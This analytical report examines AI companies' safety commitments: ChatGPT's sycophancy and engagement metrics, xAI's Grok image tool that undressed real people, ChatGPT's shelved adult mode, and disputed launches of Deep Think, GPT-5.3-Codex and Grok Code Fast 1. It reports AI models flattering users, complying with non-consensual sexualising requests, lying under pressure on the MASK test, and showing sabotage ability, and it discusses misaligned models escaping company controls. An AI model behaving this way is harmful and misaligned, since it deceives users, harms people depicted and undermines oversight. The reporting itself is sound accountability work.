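OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company builds ChatGPT to help people reach their goals, and pays attention to whether they return because that shows it is useful enough to come back to. The work of Ibrahim and colleagues gives reason to doubt that returning shows usefulness, because people preferred to keep talking to a sycophantic model although such a model had not given them better information. A count of visits cannot show whether people returned because ChatGPT was useful or only because it was pleasant.

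After April 2025 OpenAI also promised to change how it approves updates. It would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as a reason to stop a launch, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement and the A/B test looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests to its reviews, let some volunteers try certain updates early and explain even small updates to users. Under the first rule, Model Behavior's objection could have stopped HH. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has followed this rule since, because updates it stops never reach the public.

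Outsiders can test the models OpenAI does release, and GPT-5 was an improvement on GPT-4o. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the share of sycophantic answers in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In real use, OpenAI found that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Independent testers broadly agreed that GPT-5 was better. The child safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found a marked improvement, except in how GPT-5 responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

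These tests came before or around the time of the Code Orange, so they cannot show what OpenAI did under the pressure that followed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used GPT-4o and a later model, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released during the code red. Each model held conversations on 30 tasks, and another model rated the answers for agreement and flattery. The two models' pooled answers were sycophantic on average, but a comparison with other developers' models found no substantial trend toward more sycophancy over time. Such a trend should have appeared if competition were steadily pushing companies to make their models more flattering.

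In September 2026 some users still complained that ChatGPT flattered everyone, but a reporter's five informal tests did not support this complaint, according to TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*. A month later Common Sense Media, which had taken part in the favourable tests of GPT-5, judged OpenAI's new ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

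## Sexual content: Grok's image editing and ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025, Altman promised adults erotic conversations with ChatGPT. xAI, a smaller rival that Elon Musk founded in 2023 to compete with the leading AI companies, already offered something similar. During 2025, its chatbot, Grok, gained a flirtatious animated companion and a "spicy" mode for generating video. In December, xAI gave everyone on X, Musk's social network, a tool that could undress people in photographs. OpenAI delayed its adult mode twice and then shelved it.

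xAI and OpenAI both had to decide how far to loosen their limits on sexual content, but their products put different people at risk. Erotic chat mainly affects the adult who asks for it, unless a child gains access, while image editing also affects the person in the photograph, who may not know about it.

### How xAI loosened Grok's limits

The most detailed account is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. Musk and xAI did not answer their detailed request for comment.

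xAI employs hundreds of "AI tutors", who label Grok's outputs to improve them. It originally told staff to skip sexual material so that the model would not learn to produce it. In spring 2025 it asked tutors to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and violent content, and by summer the old rule had gone. One person who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. That person had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. This is one worker's impression, but users were also complaining publicly by then. A post on X in June about Grok's edits of real women got more than 27 million views.

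Musk spent much more time at xAI after he left his US government role in May. In meetings he promoted a new measure, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people talked to Grok. Within weeks xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion. Its written instructions were to be possessive, to demand the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be ready for explicit sexual talk. Another companion's instructions were to add a question or a story if the conversation stalled.

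X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They also had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. X normally caught child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones. This worked tolerably well for old material but was nearly useless against newly edited images, which weren't in the database.

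For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Three of the senior staff responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving. The editing tool went live on X later that month.

### The editing feature and the steps back from it

The feature appeared on December 29, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, as republished by Newswav. A user could alter a real person's picture with a request as short as "put her in a bikini". Other companies' image tools could have produced some of these pictures if the companies had allowed it. David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, thought Grok was different because xAI had built the tool into a social network. Anyone with an account could make an image, and it could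 spread at once.

On January 9, X limited the feature to paying users. The Nation (2026) pointed out that X was now selling its deepfake generator as part of an $8 monthly subscription, and quoted a British activist who called this "the monetization of abuse". The paywall meant fewer people could use the tool, and subscribers are easier to trace than anonymous accounts. But anyone willing to pay could still use it, and X now had a financial reason to want more people to do so.

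X went further on January 14, saying it would block pictures of real people in underwear, swimwear or similarly skimpy outfits, but only "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal". xAI promised the same for the separate Grok app. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carries a report that attributes this change to pressure from European regulators. X enforced the rule by blocking the function based on the user's location, and later restricted image creation and editing through the Grok account on X to paying subscribers, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*.

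The wording made local law the limit. Musk had likewise said that Grok's operating principle is to obey the laws of each country or state. Under such a policy, Grok can keep making these images in any country that has not banned them. The Post found that US users could still make them in the Grok app after the announcement, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the app was still digitally undressing people. Reuters found that Grok would make sexualised images even when the user said that the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

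### How many images Grok made

The most widely quoted figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online abuse. It estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok generated over the period, and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised. Applying that share to all the images gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, or about 190 a minute.

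With a sample of this size, chance could move the 3 million estimate by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less certain. If 23,000 of 4.6 million images showed children, that is one in 200, or about 100 images in the sample, so chance could put the true number anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could affect both estimates more than chance does, because someone has to judge what counts as sexualised and whether a person who looks young is under 18.

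The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts contained sexualised images of women. According to Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and looked at how much clothing the people in the images were wearing.

| Count | Period | What it measured | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 11 days from December 29 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3.0 million |
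| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | People in "minimal attire" | 53% | None given |

Most of the gap between 3 million and 1.8 million comes from what each group counted. CCDH's total included almost 2 million images of women, which is close to the Times' figure even before allowing for the two extra days.

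These numbers are not counts of crimes, since some of the images may show adults who edited their own photographs, or people who do not exist. Musk said in January that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok. An image can sexualise a child without nudity, so his statement neither directly contradicts nor answers CCDH's finding.

### What the regulators have done

Several countries banned Grok in January, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. On January 12, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of illegal content and protected children. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. On January 15, Ofcom called X's new restrictions a "welcome development" but kept the case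 open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. Britain's data protection regulator and California's attorney general also began investigations.

Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X after nine months. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that users who had not proved their age could, in certain circumstances, still see pornography on X. This problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the duties about children's access to harmful content, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content such as intimate images shared without consent. As of its October 14 update, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision. The case concerns the social network X, so a ruling may not settle what the separate Grok app can do.

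The European Commission opened its own case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to look for and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of building Grok into its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok in these reports because Grok is either part of X or closely enough tied to it. If the Commission agrees, it could find a breach without proving how many illegal images Grok made.

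That case was still undecided at the start of December 2026. The EU had fined X €120 million in late 2025, but for misleading blue checkmarks, not for Grok. The US Justice Department is now supporting X's attempt to have that fine annulled, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). A fine over Grok would probably meet similar resistance.

French prosecutors have gone furthest. In April they summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, for voluntary interviews (Fortune, 2026). By May they had reportedly opened a criminal investigation of Musk and X over child abuse images and deepfakes, among other matters (Davies, 2026).

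The EU also changed its AI Act, which since the start of December has prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The ban covers apps built for this purpose and, as Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains, systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. The second part could apply to a general tool like Grok, because regulators would not have to show that xAI intended it for undressing people. Vergnolle doubts that more rules will help if regulators do not enforce the ones they have.

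X blocked the feature's worst use in some places 16 days after launching it. Public outrage, national bans and new investigations came within those 16 days, but Ofcom and the Commission had still not imposed a penalty almost a year later. In the two-company game, a fine deters a launch only if the company expects to pay it. Other companies could reasonably expect a similar launch to cause a scandal quickly, but so far this case gives them little reason to expect a quick fine.

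### Whether competition explains xAI's choices

xAI clearly wanted more users, and its staff connected the new sexual content with that aim. Whether rivals were the reason is harder to establish. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Grok's app had long ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's store, that this was a sore spot for Musk, and that he had accused the major players of colluding against it. Musk had also sold Grok from the beginning as an edgier alternative to "woke" competitors. This is better evidence of competition than OpenAI left behind in April 2025, because it shows Musk measuring Grok against ChatGPT. However, nobody has published a message or memo in which xAI decided on the editing feature because of a rival. "User active seconds" is a measure that a monopolist might use too.

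The scandal coincided with growth for Grok. It entered Apple's top ten free apps, and its average daily downloads from January 1 to 19 were 72% higher than in the same period of December, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower. Musk boasted that Grok was reaching first place in one country after another and contrasted it with competitors' products. His posts show that he welcomed the growth, but he wrote them after the feature was released.

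The 72% figure is also hard to interpret. It counts downloads, so it includes people who opened the app once out of curiosity after seeing it in the news. Musk was also promoting a new Grok model at the time. And X tightened its limits twice during those 19 days, so the period covers both a permissive Grok and a somewhat stricter one. The download figures are as consistent with the view that any publicity attracts users as with the view that loose limits do.

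French prosecutors suspect a different motive. In March they told US authorities that someone may have generated the controversy deliberately to inflate the value of X and xAI, and that Musk may have encouraged it, according to eNCA's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*. If they are right, xAI was competing for investors' attention as much as for users. Prosecutors have not published the evidence needed to judge this suspicion.

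xAI does not seem to have acted out of fear that others would offer the feature first. The biggest AI companies had strict limits on editing images of real people, so xAI had nobody to match. In the two-company game it resembles the company that offers the risky feature while its rival withholds it and earns 14 instead of 10. A smaller company has more to gain from such a move, since it has few customers to offend and many to win. David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta until 2023, told the Post that limits on realistic images of real people are now coming down across the industry, as companies try to show that their user bases are growing.

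### ChatGPT's adult mode, from announcement to shelving

OpenAI prepared for adult content by working on a system to estimate users' ages, which it described in September 2025. If the system judged someone to be under 18, ChatGPT would block graphic sexual content and apply other rules for teenagers. Users whose age was uncertain would also get the under-18 version, and adults could prove their age to leave it, according to BrainAI Pro's *Building Towards Age Prediction* (2025).

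A month later Altman announced on X that OpenAI was confident it could keep minors out of sexually explicit conversations, and that it wanted to "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI planned the release for December, moved it to the first quarter of 2026, and in March delayed it again to work on higher-priority tasks. Later that month it told the Financial Times it had put the feature on hold indefinitely, as Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports. It said it would first study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and of emotional attachment to chatbots.

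OpenAI gave no new date, and it had already discussed internally whether to drop the project. The age-specific product it announced that August was for teenagers.

Part of the trouble was that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found this harder to reverse reliably than they had expected. When they trained on data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). xAI had faced the same choice about training data and let its staff label more of it.

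### What a 12% error could mean

The age-prediction system misclassified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The article also reports that ChatGPT has 100 million underage users a week. If the error rate holds for all of them, the system would treat about 12 million minors as adults every week.

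The Next Web instead reports an error rate of about 10% and applies it to users of all ages. This may be a looser version of the same figure. But if both are correct, they also suggest how many adults the system would take for children. With ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, a 10% error rate means 80 million mistakes, of which 12 million are minors and the other 68 million must be adults:

| | System says adult | System says under 18 |
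|---|---|---|
| 100 million minors | 12 million | 88 million |
| 700 million adults | 632 million | 68 million |

On these assumptions, fewer than 2% of the people the system accepts as adults would be children, but the service is so large that even this small share would be a large number of children. OpenAI could let fewer minors through by requiring more certainty before it treats anyone as an adult, but then more than 68 million adults would have to prove their age or accept a product made for teenagers.

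The 12 million is an upper estimate of how many minors could have reached adult mode by mistake. Many would never have looked for it, but if one in twenty had, that would still be 600,000 a week. The app's code, where the project was called "Citron Mode", also pointed to a planned age check for users over 18. If OpenAI had required an identity document from everyone who wanted the mode, far fewer children would have got in, but adults would have had to link their identity to their sexual conversations. The Next Web says OpenAI was relying on prediction instead of such checks.

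The figure also doesn't show how old the misjudged users were. The 12% could be mostly 17-year-olds a few months short of adulthood, or it could include many 13-year-olds, which would be much worse. It is unclear whether OpenAI measured the rate on a test set or on real users, who would have a reason to write like adults once that could get them into adult mode. The 100 million must be an estimate too, since OpenAI would not need to predict users' ages if it knew which of them were minors.

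### Who stopped it

OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed adult mode. Its members worried that people would form unhealthy emotional attachments, and one warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". At the time, the company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Some employees doubted that erotic chat had anything to do with the company's mission of building AI that benefits humanity.

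The board had taken its position before OpenAI shelved the project, so its opposition alone was evidently not enough. Investors may have made the difference. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". OpenAI had also missed its dates twice by then, and the age system still did not work well enough. Outsiders cannot tell which of these factors led OpenAI to shelve the project.

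In the same week, OpenAI announced that it was ending Sora, its video-generating app, and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney that had depended on the app. Investors preferred a "super app" that would combine ChatGPT with coding assistants and change how businesses work. OpenAI shifted its effort towards productivity tools and software agents.

That shift suggests that competition doesn't always loosen limits. OpenAI was under heavy pressure from rivals throughout these months, and the "Code Orange" message had told staff to raise daily use. But the most valuable new customers were businesses, and a bank choosing software for its employees has no use for an erotic chatbot and may dislike the association. Competition for those customers gave OpenAI a reason to hold back. The evidence that competition drove the decision is indirect, since none of the published accounts quotes an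 investor naming a rival. There is clearer evidence that adult mode was expected to make too little money.

xAI stood in nearly the opposite position. It was trying to get noticed in a market where ChatGPT was the default choice, and controversy helped with that.

### Whether adults should be able to choose

The case for adult mode begins with the fact that adults can lawfully read and write erotica. A company that bars all of it imposes its own taste on hundreds of millions of people, and a filter crude enough to do so also hinders novelists and people with questions about sex. Users who can't get adult content from ChatGPT can go to smaller, less scrutinised companies that already sell AI-generated versions. OpenAI has more safety staff than those companies and more to lose from a scandal, so its version might well be safer.

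That last argument depends on who would use adult mode. It could reduce harm if it mostly drew people away from worse services, but it would add to the harm if it mostly introduced erotic chat to people who had never looked for it, which is a serious possibility given the size of ChatGPT's audience. OpenAI could learn something about the mix of users from a small trial with age-verified adults, but that would mean experimenting on people's attachments.

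Opponents also question how freely users choose. An erotic novel does nothing to stop a reader from putting it down, but xAI instructed Ani to be jealous and to keep the user talking. A lonely person who comes back each night may be responding to a product designed to be hard to leave. OpenAI's version might have been gentler, but some users had already shown signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT without any erotic mode. Nobody yet knows how much sexual conversation would add to that attachment, and OpenAI said it would study the question. Delay is reasonable given that uncertainty, since adults who want erotica in the meantime have plenty of other sources.

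Respect for adults' choices is a much weaker argument for Grok's editing feature, because someone other than the user bears the harm. The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, found Grok-made images of herself bent over in dental floss and set on fire. Checking the user's age would not have helped her. Musk's stated rule for the US, which allows "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", would be defensible as a matter of adult choice if Grok could reliably tell imaginary people from real ones and adults from children. The events of January give little reason to think it could.

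### Protections for teenagers after adult mode

Shelving adult mode gave OpenAI one less reason to get age prediction right, but teenagers' protections still depend on it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, promising stronger safeguards and a focus on learning. Common Sense Media's testers judged it an unacceptable risk in October and found that it behaved much like the version it replaced. Robbie Torney, who runs the group's AI programmes, told Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that parents would expect the chatbot to alert them if their child was in trouble, not to act like a friend and not to do homework for their child. It fell short on all three in the tests.

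OpenAI was also replacing the models that ChatGPT runs on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) records that users of the free and cheapest plans got a new default model on August 6. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna to free users, although Luna had scored lower than its predecessor on tests concerning users under 18. By contrast, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, applies age-appropriate limits more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

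Teenagers are probably less likely than adults to pay for a subscription, so a weakness in the free model is likely to reach more of them than an improvement in an expensive one. The lower test score means that OpenAI accepted worse results for teenagers in order to give free users a newer model. It does not measure how many teenagers received a harmful answer, since developers usually fill such tests with difficult requests. Teenagers whom the age-prediction system mistakes for adults would not get the under-18 rules from either model.

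## Three releases disputed under the companies' own safety rules

OpenAI's safety framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it barely applied to a flattering chatbot or an adult mode. Models that write code and solve scientific problems could do harm closer to that scale, and companies have made more specific promises about them. Critics accused xAI in August 2025, and OpenAI and Google in February 2026, of breaking such promises when each released a new product.

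Many of the charges come from the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks AI companies' safety promises. Gallagher sets them out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The group wants stricter rules for the industry, so its interpretations are worth checking against the companies' own documents.

### Google's updated Deep Think mode

On February 12, 2026, Google released what it called a major upgrade to Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for hard problems in science and engineering. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Ultra subscribers and selected researchers and businesses could use the new version immediately. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* compared it with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in subjects such as mathematics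 and chemistry, but Google published no new tests of dangerous abilities.

The disputed rule is in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Google promises to assess the risks of each new frontier model and of any later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It looks for such increases with general tests, including tests of reasoning, so a jump in score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles counts as evidence, although solving them isn't dangerous in itself.

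When the Midas Project asked about new risk tests, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing tests of that model applied. Google later added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the launch was safe. A week after the launch, it released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the upgraded Deep Think was actually a way of running this newer model. He writes that Google corrected its first statement but still held that the upgrade had not triggered the framework's requirements.

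### How a mode can hide a new model

Training a model produces a set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. A reasoning mode keeps the same weights but uses more computation on each question. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) treats Deep Think as an optional setting of this kind. But Google can also change the weights and keep the name, and a subscriber who selects "Deep Think" cannot tell that they have changed.

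The ARC-AGI-2 scores help separate the two effects. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports that an earlier preview of Deep Think scored 45.1%, at about 100 times the cost of the ordinary model.

| | Without Deep Think | With Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 84.6% |

Turning on the mode added 14 points to the older model and 7.5 to the newer one. Switching to the newer model added 46 points without the mode and 39.5 with it. Most of the gain evidently came from the new model, though the split is not exact because Google may have improved the mode at the same time.

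Google's first answer would have been reasonable if the company had merely let Gemini 3 Pro reason for longer. Google says in its framework that it tries to test models with the kinds of additions later products will have, and that it need not repeat an assessment that is still appropriate. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google on similar grounds while people still believed that Deep Think ran on the old model. He argued that anyone willing to pay for enough computation could already get such results, and that companies should test what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computation. Mowshowitz objected that a ready-made mode saves a malicious user the work of building one. But tests of the old model can't establish what a model with different weights can do, however much computation they used.

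The text therefore supports the critics' view that a new assessment was needed. Deep Think's score was nearly double even that of its own earlier version, a material increase on any ordinary reading. Google had also tested the mode separately before. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) covered an earlier version, and in November 2025 Google was still testing the first Gemini 3 Deep Think for safety before a full release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Google may nonetheless have kept its promise this time if the further evaluations were thorough enough and came before the launch, but the statement Gallagher quotes gives no dates or details.

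Google's framework supports the company's position on publication, because it contains no promise to publish test results. In it, Google says only that it aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with. Critics have a stronger case under a pledge Google signed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to be publicly transparent about how it carries out its safety evaluations. But that pledge, which Fortune (2025) quotes, has exceptions for sensitive commercial information and details that would increase risk.

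Google DeepMind published the results in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Google had run the full set of tests, mostly in Deep Think mode, and found that the model reached none of the company's critical capability levels. Its score on AI research tasks, adjusted to human performance, rose from 1.04 to 1.27. In cybersecurity, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for the cost of computation. The model probably wasn't dangerous, but without the report, outsiders had only Google's word for that for a week, and Google had to correct part of what it told them.

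The label "preview" caused similar trouble in 2025, when Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card and said that a detailed report would follow when the final version was fully available, according to Fortune (2025). Since people can misuse a preview as easily as a final version, a rule works better if it applies to whatever users can access. OpenAI's framework comes closer to this because it expressly covers significant new features of an existing model when they make the earlier risk reports out of date.

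### GPT-5.3-Codex and the safeguards against misalignment

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

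A table in the framework has separate columns for capability thresholds, the risks they create and the safeguards OpenAI must then apply. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misuse when OpenAI releases the model to outsiders, and protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems.

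OpenAI added safeguards against misuse, including monitoring and identity checks for some users. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not added the required safeguards against misalignment. Strictly, the misalignment requirement applies to OpenAI's own use of the model, so OpenAI could have broken it without selling the model to anyone.

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had recently realised the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combines High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that OpenAI had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on substitute tests and the judgement of internal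 experts.

The framework's entry for High cybersecurity mentions long-range autonomy only in the risk column, as part of explaining how a model that is good at hacking could get around OpenAI's controls. The safeguards column does not make the safeguards conditional on long-range autonomy. OpenAI can fairly reply that a safeguard serves little purpose if the risk it addresses cannot arise, and that it headed the safeguards column "guidelines".

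However, the framework already covers that argument. It lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims OpenAI may use to show that it is safe from a misaligned model. OpenAI would have to make that claim in a Safeguards Report, which sets out the evidence that its protections work, and its Safety Advisory Group would review the report. The critics' reading is therefore better, because OpenAI treated a lack of autonomy as a reason the requirement did not apply, when under the framework it is one way to meet the requirement.

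Their reading also predated the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis from April 2025, concluded that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The word "probably" lends some support to OpenAI's claim that the rule was ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity. OpenAI also had time to clarify the rule, since it wrote in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card in November 2025 that it expected models to reach the High level soon.

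Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy is mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this ability. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, while its predecessor completed eight, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested better long-range autonomy. US government testers saw it make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one of the tests run by Irregular, a security firm.

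OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, although it lacked definitive evidence. For autonomy, it relied on the absence of evidence that the model had the ability. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, it would probably have needed the disputed safeguards even under its own reading of its rules.

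Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotage than earlier models when instructed to attempt it. Apollo said this might weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do. But its tests used short tasks in a simulated setting, and the model rarely deceived anyone covertly.

OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months and saw little sign of misalignment. But the monitoring took place after the model had acted, and OpenAI conceded that such monitoring would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report. A California law has required companies to follow their own frameworks since January 2026, so the dispute could have legal consequences. The state attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

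### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50% limit

xAI's rule had a number in it. In its Risk Management Framework of August 20, 2025, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a model have a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK. Eight days later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap, fast model for writing software, and offered it free in popular coding tools such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor, according to TechDevNotes' *Grok Code Fast 1*. The model's MASK score was 71.9%.

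That figure measures dishonesty, so a higher score is worse, and Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the limit by almost 22 points. MASK tests a model first with a neutral question to find out what it believes, then with a situation that pressures it to lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes after answering no to the neutral question, it has lied. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) defines the rate as the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

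xAI did not mention the limit in the model card. It wrote that the result was no serious concern because the model was meant for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. It also argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking. Yet the same card acknowledges that people can use it as a general chat model, and xAI gave this as its reason for running most of the tests it had run on Grok 4.

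Stein-Perlman (2025), in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, points out that the limit makes no exception for a model's purpose or abilities. That is true of the sentence that sets the limit, but in a looser passage at the end of the framework, xAI says the benefits of a particular type of release might conceivably outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies. For example, it might give a model that is good at hacking to trusted defenders. xAI could have tried to justify Grok Code Fast 1 under this passage, but it would have had to explain why the benefits of a public coding model outweighed the risk. The card contains no such explanation, so the text supports the charge that xAI broke its rule.

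It is less clear how dangerous the breach was. Stein-Perlman, who is no defender of xAI, thinks MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a model escaping human control, because it mostly measures whether a model lies when its instructions push it to. A model with secret aims of its own might pass easily. He also considers the 50% limit far too lenient, since evasive answers don't count as lies. By his figures, an older model, Grok 2, lied 63% of the time and answered honestly only 14% of the time.

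Gallagher says a loss of control is arguably more dangerous with a coding agent, which acts on a user's files, than with a chatbot. That is a fair objection to xAI's excuse, but xAI ran MASK without the software that lets the model act as an agent, so the 71.9% doesn't show how often the model would deceive a programmer about its work. The score is better evidence of how seriously xAI took its limit than of how much harm the model could do.

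Later scores were close to the limit. Grok 4 Fast had a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, so whether it passed depended on which mode xAI counted as the deployed system. Gallagher reports an "honesty rate" of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking but describes the score as just below the limit, so the figure is almost certainly the dishonesty rate. xAI may have trained these models to do better on the test, which would make a pass less informative.

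### What is known about the pressure from rivals

The February launches came close together, though timing alone proves little about competitive pressure. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Gemini 3 Deep Think* noted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 came out at the same time, about a week before Google's upgrade. Google's upgraded model scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 68.8% for Opus 4.6.

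The evidence that competition played a role is somewhat stronger for OpenAI. Nolan describes GPT-5.3-Codex as part of OpenAI's effort to reclaim its lead in AI coding. This explains why OpenAI wanted to release the model, but it doesn't show that OpenAI read its safety rule narrowly to release it sooner. The framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a rival's less careful release, if it announces the change. OpenAI did not invoke this clause in the system card.

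The claim that competition motivated Google and xAI is an inference. Google compared Deep Think with its rivals' models, as companies routinely do at a launch. xAI promoted its model by saying existing models were not built for this kind of coding, which shows it wanted their customers. Neither fact explains a missing report or an ignored limit. xAI's safety team was tiny, so the company may have lacked the staff or the interest to enforce its own rule.

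Competition helps explain why the companies did not wait. Google published its test results within a week, and OpenAI could have amended an unclear sentence before the launch. A company without rivals would lose little from such delays. But carelessness would lead to the same haste, and no internal message has come to light that shows which was the cause.

### Companies as judges of their own rules

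Each company wrote its own rule, ran or arranged the tests, and decided whether the results allowed a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Senior executives can reject its recommendations.

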